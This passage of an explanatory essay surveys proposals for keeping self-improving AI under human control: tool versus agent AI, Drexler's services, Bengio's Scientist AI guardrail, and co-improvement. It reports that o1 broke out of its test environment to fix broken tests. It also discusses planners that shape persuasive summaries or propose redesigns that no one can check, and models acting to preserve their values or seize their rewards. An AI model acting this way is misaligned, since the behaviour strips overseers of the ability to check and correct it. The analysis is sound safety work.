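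Requiring the AI to raise human intelligence in every cycle would make the improvement loop enormously slower, which may be an advantage. Cortese also claims that this requirement avoids the need for a goal that survives self-modification. But the AI would have to keep treating the step as necessary after every rewrite, even when skipping it would save a great deal of time, so the requirement raises the same problem as any other permanent goal.

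### What retraining can show about goal preservation

A language model has no line of code that states its goal, so developers must infer whatever values it has from its behavior. They can retrain the model and check whether its values have changed. Values that don't change are robust to that kind of training, but this is only indirect evidence about self-modification, because the developers chose the change. Everitt and colleagues make a similar distinction in their framework, where an agent that acts differently because a standard learning algorithm has updated it hasn't modified itself.

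Values could also survive retraining for reasons unrelated to Omohundro's argument, such as new examples that were too few or too similar to the old ones. Omohundro predicts, more specifically, that a system able to foresee a change to its goal will act to prevent it.

A system like SEAL, in which the model writes its own training examples, would allow a closer test. Experimenters could tell some copies of a model that their examples will shape their successor's values, and tell other copies that the examples will affect only its skill at arithmetic. They would then train successors on each set of examples in the same way. If the first group's successors consistently stayed closer to the original model's values than the second group's did, the models would be preserving their values in roughly Omohundro's sense. The experimenters would have to repeat the test over many generations to learn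 whether the values last, since a small drift in each generation could add up to a different goal.

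## Proposals to keep advanced AI a tool

If nobody can be sure that a system will keep a good goal while it rewrites itself, a cautious developer might prefer an AI that only gives advice. It would work out what to do, and a person would decide whether to do it.

### Karnofsky's proposal

Holden Karnofsky put forward the best-known version on 11 May 2012, in a long critique of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of the part about tools, describes two programs that differ only in their last step:

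1. Both calculate which action would score highest on some measure P, using a fixed set of data D.
2. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including the best action, its likely results and other actions that score well. The agent carries out the best action.

Karnofsky used Google Maps as his model. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then shows the best one, and a driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky wrote that the program has no reason to trick anyone, because it only scores and displays routes. He thought nearly all software worked this way. He expected programmers to be able to separate scoring from acting in much more advanced systems too, and then leave out the instruction to act.

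Unlike an "oracle", which is usually imagined as an AI with its own goals that people keep in a box, Karnofsky's tool has no goals to contain. If it needs more data, it can recommend collecting them, and people can review such recommendations less closely as they gain experience.

Many people had told Karnofsky that advanced AI would almost certainly come from a program rewriting its own source code, and that this would inevitably produce an agent. He rejected both claims. He wrote that self-improving algorithms sounded powerful but had not led to many "explosions" in software so far. He also expected any software good enough at improving itself to be capable enough already to serve as a powerful tool. Finally, he argued that a tool could improve itself for a set number of rounds, or up to a set level of intelligence, and produce a new tool at the end.

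The last answer is good because it shows that self-improvement doesn't have to end in an agent. The finished planner would stay the same between uses, and people could test it before relying on it. But if the process runs for 50 rounds and a person sees only the final planner, the criterion determines every choice along the way, as it would in a system that never stopped. A person who approved each round instead would have to understand 50 redesigns.

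### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered with four points in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, where he called the proposed system a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle".

Yudkowsky began by arguing that building a tool AI would require much the same skills as building an agent. Either system needs a predictive model of the world, for instance, and some way to locate the user within that model. This seems right, but two systems can require the same skills to build without being equally dangerous. He also granted that the builders of a planner that never modified itself would avoid the problems specific to self-modification, though he considered these only one part of the work.

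He doubted that anyone could build a superhuman planner without self-improvement, and used Rubik's Cube to show why. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. Nobody could have done this by intuition alone, without understanding the puzzle's structure and writing new code. To outdo them, a planner would also have to write and run new programs, even if it left its own code alone. That makes planning rather hard to separate from self-improvement, since a planner that writes a better search program for one question could easily keep it for the next.

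Yudkowsky's next point was that the planner has hidden difficulties of its own. Karnofsky had sketched it as a short program that goes through every possible action, predicts the outcome, scores it by what the user wants and reports the winner. Yudkowsky found four components in this sketch that nobody had explained:

- one that understands what the user wants
- one that predicts what actions will do
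- one that finds good plans without trying every action
- one that explains the result

A planner that never changes itself still has to rank plans, so its designers still have to state what makes a plan good. Freezing the planner only preserves that statement, along with any mistakes in it.

The person's choice does make such mistakes less harmful. If a program ranks routes only by time and sends lorries past a school, a driver who knows the area can take another road, even though P never mentioned schools. A tool can therefore use a cruder criterion than an agent if its users can recognise a bad plan. Users can usually recognise a bad route. But if the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible move sequences, too many for a person to check. If a planning program proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer,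 people can't work out for themselves whether the protein will fold as predicted.

Telling the planner to make its plans understandable creates another problem, because it also needs a criterion for what counts as a good explanation. Yudkowsky adapted an example from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The planner replies that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

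In the discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, one participant objected that this is how an agent works. A tool would tend to choose its answer separately from the way it presents the answer, so the wording wouldn't serve the goal. The difference depends on what the planner scores, as in this invented case:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the user carries it out | 100 | 80 |
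| Chance that the user carries it out | 50% | 95% |
| Value of showing it to the user | 50 | 76 |

A planner recommends A if it ranks plans by the top row and B if it ranks them by the bottom row. In the second case, it could raise B's score further by describing B more persuasively. Programmers can choose the top row, so the objection is valid within its limits.

The planner must still leave things out of its summary. Armstrong argued in *Tools versus agents* that once plans become too complicated to read, the criterion for a good summary takes the place of the agent's goal. A plan might be a long series of computer commands that people would judge by a one-line description. They couldn't choose the best kind of summary by comparing examples, because they wouldn't know what the summaries left out. Commenters replied that designers could make the planner's reasoning readable, or have simpler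 AIs monitor more complex ones. Either would help only as far as people could follow the reasoning or trust the monitors.

Yudkowsky then responded to Karnofsky's complaint that the Singularity Institute had hardly discussed tools. He said tool AI wasn't an obvious solution, since John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, I. J. Good and many others had thought about the problem without proposing it. This answers the complaint, but has no bearing on whether tools are safer. He was more persuasive in arguing that Karnofsky had generalised from the programs people look at, when most software acts without asking permission. A computer reallocates its memory without consulting anyone, and a car applies stability control without first suggesting it to the driver.

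Yudkowsky ends his reply by arguing that AI safety needs full-time specialists, and that they would be the right people to decide whether to build such a planner. This is hard to object to, but it isn't an argument against tools. He also admitted that he had made little progress in stating precisely what a person's approval of an AI's suggestion adds.

Karnofsky replied in the comments with a procedure. It starts with AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, but has the program print its best policy instead of following it. People question the program about the policy's effects, adjust it until the policy looks safe, and then carry out the policy by other means. They automate more only after many good results.

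Yudkowsky answered that AIXI can aim only at patterns in its own sensory input. It predicts that input with a vast mixture of programs, and nobody knows which parts of those programs represent people or buildings, so its users couldn't give it a goal about them. This objection is serious for AIXI but weaker for a language model, which people can question in English, although the model's answers may not reflect how it reached its plan.

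### Approving a redesign that nobody can check

A planner might propose changes to itself even if it has no goal of growing. Armstrong (2014) pointed out in *Tools want to become agents* that a planner looks for the best use of its owner's resources, which include the planner itself. Plans that upgrade it or give it more to do may therefore rank highly.

Suppose the warehouse planner described earlier proposes a new version of itself. The redesign replaces 40,000 lines of code and, according to its summary, would make planning 30 per cent faster with no loss of quality. The engineer can't check that much code, so she runs the new version on 500 past days of deliveries and approves it when it passes.

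The new version is faster partly because it skips a check. On one day in 1,000, skipping that check will leave pallets in front of a fire exit. The chance that 500 randomly chosen days include no such day is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, she would need records for about 3,000 days, or more than eight years.

She is worse off if the planner compared many redesigns before showing her any. Suppose it compared 100, and the ten fastest all skip the check. If it shows her only those ten, every design she sees is flawed, although the other 90 are sound. This can happen without any deception, because the planner ranked the designs by speed and reported the ranking correctly.

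Her approval still has some value. She could have refused, and she can restore the old version. She could also try the redesign in one small warehouse, ask for a simpler but slower one, or demand a list of every check the new version drops. But if she does none of this, and later tests only compare each proposal with the version in use, those tests won't reveal the missing check either, because both versions will lack it.

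### Competition and learning

Even a perfectly safe tool won't help much if everyone prefers agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that people will usually choose agents because agents are more useful and better at learning.

The economic argument is that people slow things down. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to reach a decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. A person may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. Later, players who weren't grandmasters left most of the play to the programs, but still contributed a lot by picking among the programs' suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided the games.

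The less familiar argument is that being able to choose actions helps a program learn. Such a program can also choose which examples to study, how long to work on a hard question and how to design its own network. For example, a collection of random robot-arm movements may not contain a successful grip, so a program that only studied the collection couldn't learn to grip anything. A program that tries out movements can build on its best attempts. Gwern adds that an agent can restrict itself to giving answers, so the best agent should be at least as capable as the best tool. This assumes that the agent can learn when not to act.

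But many of these "actions" take place inside the computer. Karnofsky's tool could choose its own training examples, or redesign its network, and still leave every decision about the outside world to a person. In the earlier table of agency and self-improvement, it would move down a row but stay in the same column. So the argument about learning is better evidence that tools will start improving themselves than that they will act without permission.

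By 2026 the economic forecast looks right. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI, explains that laboratories are building agents because users want them and they make business sense. It adds that training a model to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whatever its engineers intend. One of its examples is o1, an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. People are still involved, since Anthropic says Claude does research under human supervision.

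The evidence about learning is more mixed. Language models get much of their ability by predicting a fixed body of text, as tools do in Gwern's account, and developers later train them to act. The same model can answer questions in a chat window or run commands on a computer, depending on its scaffold. This supports Karnofsky's view that acting is a separable step. But that step is also easy to restore, so a system may remain a tool only until its operator changes the scaffold.

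### Drexler's AI services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned the assumption that recursive improvement needs a system that rewrites itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) reasons that if AI can gradually automate any human task, it can gradually automate AI research and development, which consists of tasks that people do now. These include designing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network designs and testing applications. None of these tasks requires a system that can do everything, so separate systems could perform them as services.

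Suppose a hospital wants a translation system for its patients. One development service collects the hospital's requirements, another generates designs, a third trains candidate systems, and others test them for faults. The hospital receives a version that does not change during use. Data from many hospitals go back to the development services, which build and test an upgrade. The translation system has no mechanism for modifying itself.

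The same process can produce a better service for designing networks, which then helps build the next one, so this loop also runs through many systems. Drexler treats general intelligence as the ability to keep developing new services, which a pool of services can have even if no single service does.

In Drexler's model, AI can speed up AI research, perhaps explosively, without anyone having to build a self-rewriting mind. The version people use can also once again be the version that was tested. Drexler argued that self-transforming agents would offer so little extra value that developers would have hardly any reason to build them.

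The model leaves open who controls the direction of improvement. Developing a service involves choices that the client's request doesn't specify, and a fixed product can come out of a process that nobody is following. Drexler wanted strong human guidance for applications but relatively little for basic research, where people could watch from outside the central loop without slowing it down. This would be reasonable if better training methods were harmless until someone applied them, but a flaw in a training method could end up in every product made with it, and the people guiding one product might not notice a pattern across all of them.

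Drexler also warned that AI services could help people build dangerous agents, and that more study is needed on the conditions that would keep the system as a whole from behaving like an agent. He thought a system could optimise its advice without optimising it to be accepted, which corresponds to using the top row in the example of plans A and B, but competition might still favour systems with perversely appealing messages.

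Developers have followed part of this model, generally releasing fixed versions and making improvements in a separate process. But they also use agents within that process. Although these agents don't transform themselves, they are much broader than the specialised services Drexler had in mind.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, has proposed a system much like Karnofsky's tool, but he considers more carefully how training might turn it into an agent. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call the system "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part generates theories to explain data, and another uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true.

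Bengio and colleagues want to avoid agency because nobody knows how to set an agent's goals so that they rule out unwanted behaviour. A model that learns by imitating people may pick up their instinct for self-preservation, and a model that learns by maximising rewards may try to take control of the rewards. They suggest using Scientist AI to help scientists, to check the actions of AI agents, and to help build even smarter AI more safely. The last use would make Scientist AI part of an improvement loop.

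*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact design for a model called the "Predictor". The model's training data separate facts from claims. If a company announces that its product is safe, the data record that the company said so and leave open whether the product is safe.

Training must also be "consequence-invariant", which means that developers never select a Predictor for the effects its predictions have in use. They may choose the version that best explains a fixed set of data, but not the version whose answers pleased customers. A laboratory that kept whichever successor did best after release would break the rule.

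Any agency comes from the scaffold, whose code people can audit, and the Predictor checks proposed actions before the scaffold carries them out. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes a software patch. In the design by Bengio and colleagues, the guardrail blocks an action when:

log(odds of harm with the action ÷ odds of harm without it) > α

Suppose the warehouse redesign would raise the chance of a serious accident from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The odds would be about ten times higher, and the natural logarithm of ten is about 2.3. With a threshold α of 1, the system would withhold the redesign because 2.3 exceeds the threshold.

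People thus supply the criterion, both when developers choose the training objective and when people decide which harms the guardrail should look for and how much risk to accept. The guardrail can reject a change automatically. The scaffold's rules determine whether a change that passes goes ahead at once or waits for a person's approval.

The 2026 paper's main safety result has a simple form:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

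Before training favours some Predictors over others, a certain share of those at each level of training error is dangerous. R is the largest of these shares, and C is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase it. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. These figures are invented. The paper argues that R and C are both small but does not measure them.

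The result covers Predictors that would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. It doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data, so it wouldn't help with the blocked fire exit if the data showed no sign of the problem. It also doesn't cover misuse or the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor.

### Co-improvement

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta's AI laboratory FAIR, propose that developers build AI specifically to do AI research together with people. The proposal doesn't try to stop AI from acting. In co-improvement, people keep working with the system after building it, instead of leaving it to improve itself, and both are supposed to become more capable.

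Proponents of people and AI doing research together expect it to be faster than leaving the research to AI, because AI isn't yet ready to do the whole job and people and AI are good at different things. Past breakthroughs took researchers much effort and many dead ends, so a good AI collaborator could save them time. Proponents also expect collaboration to be safer, since people who take part in every step have more chances to steer. Developers would create benchmarks for research collaboration and train models to do well on them, much as they have done for coding.

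Weston and Foerster want people and AI to supply the criterion jointly. They would choose problems, write benchmarks, evaluate results and even develop the AI's values together. They would also decide together whether to accept a change, but the proposal doesn't give either side the final say if they disagree. That gap could become serious, because a person who depends on the AI to explain the results may be in much the same position as the engineer with 40,000 lines of code.

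The two researchers expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects, and success to lead to a superintelligence that can improve itself. Co-improvement is therefore better described as a supervised route to something like a mature seed AI than as an alternative to one. The history of advanced chess suggests that co-improvement's speed advantage may not last. If people eventually become the weaker partner in AI research too, a laboratory will have to accept slower progress to keep them involved.
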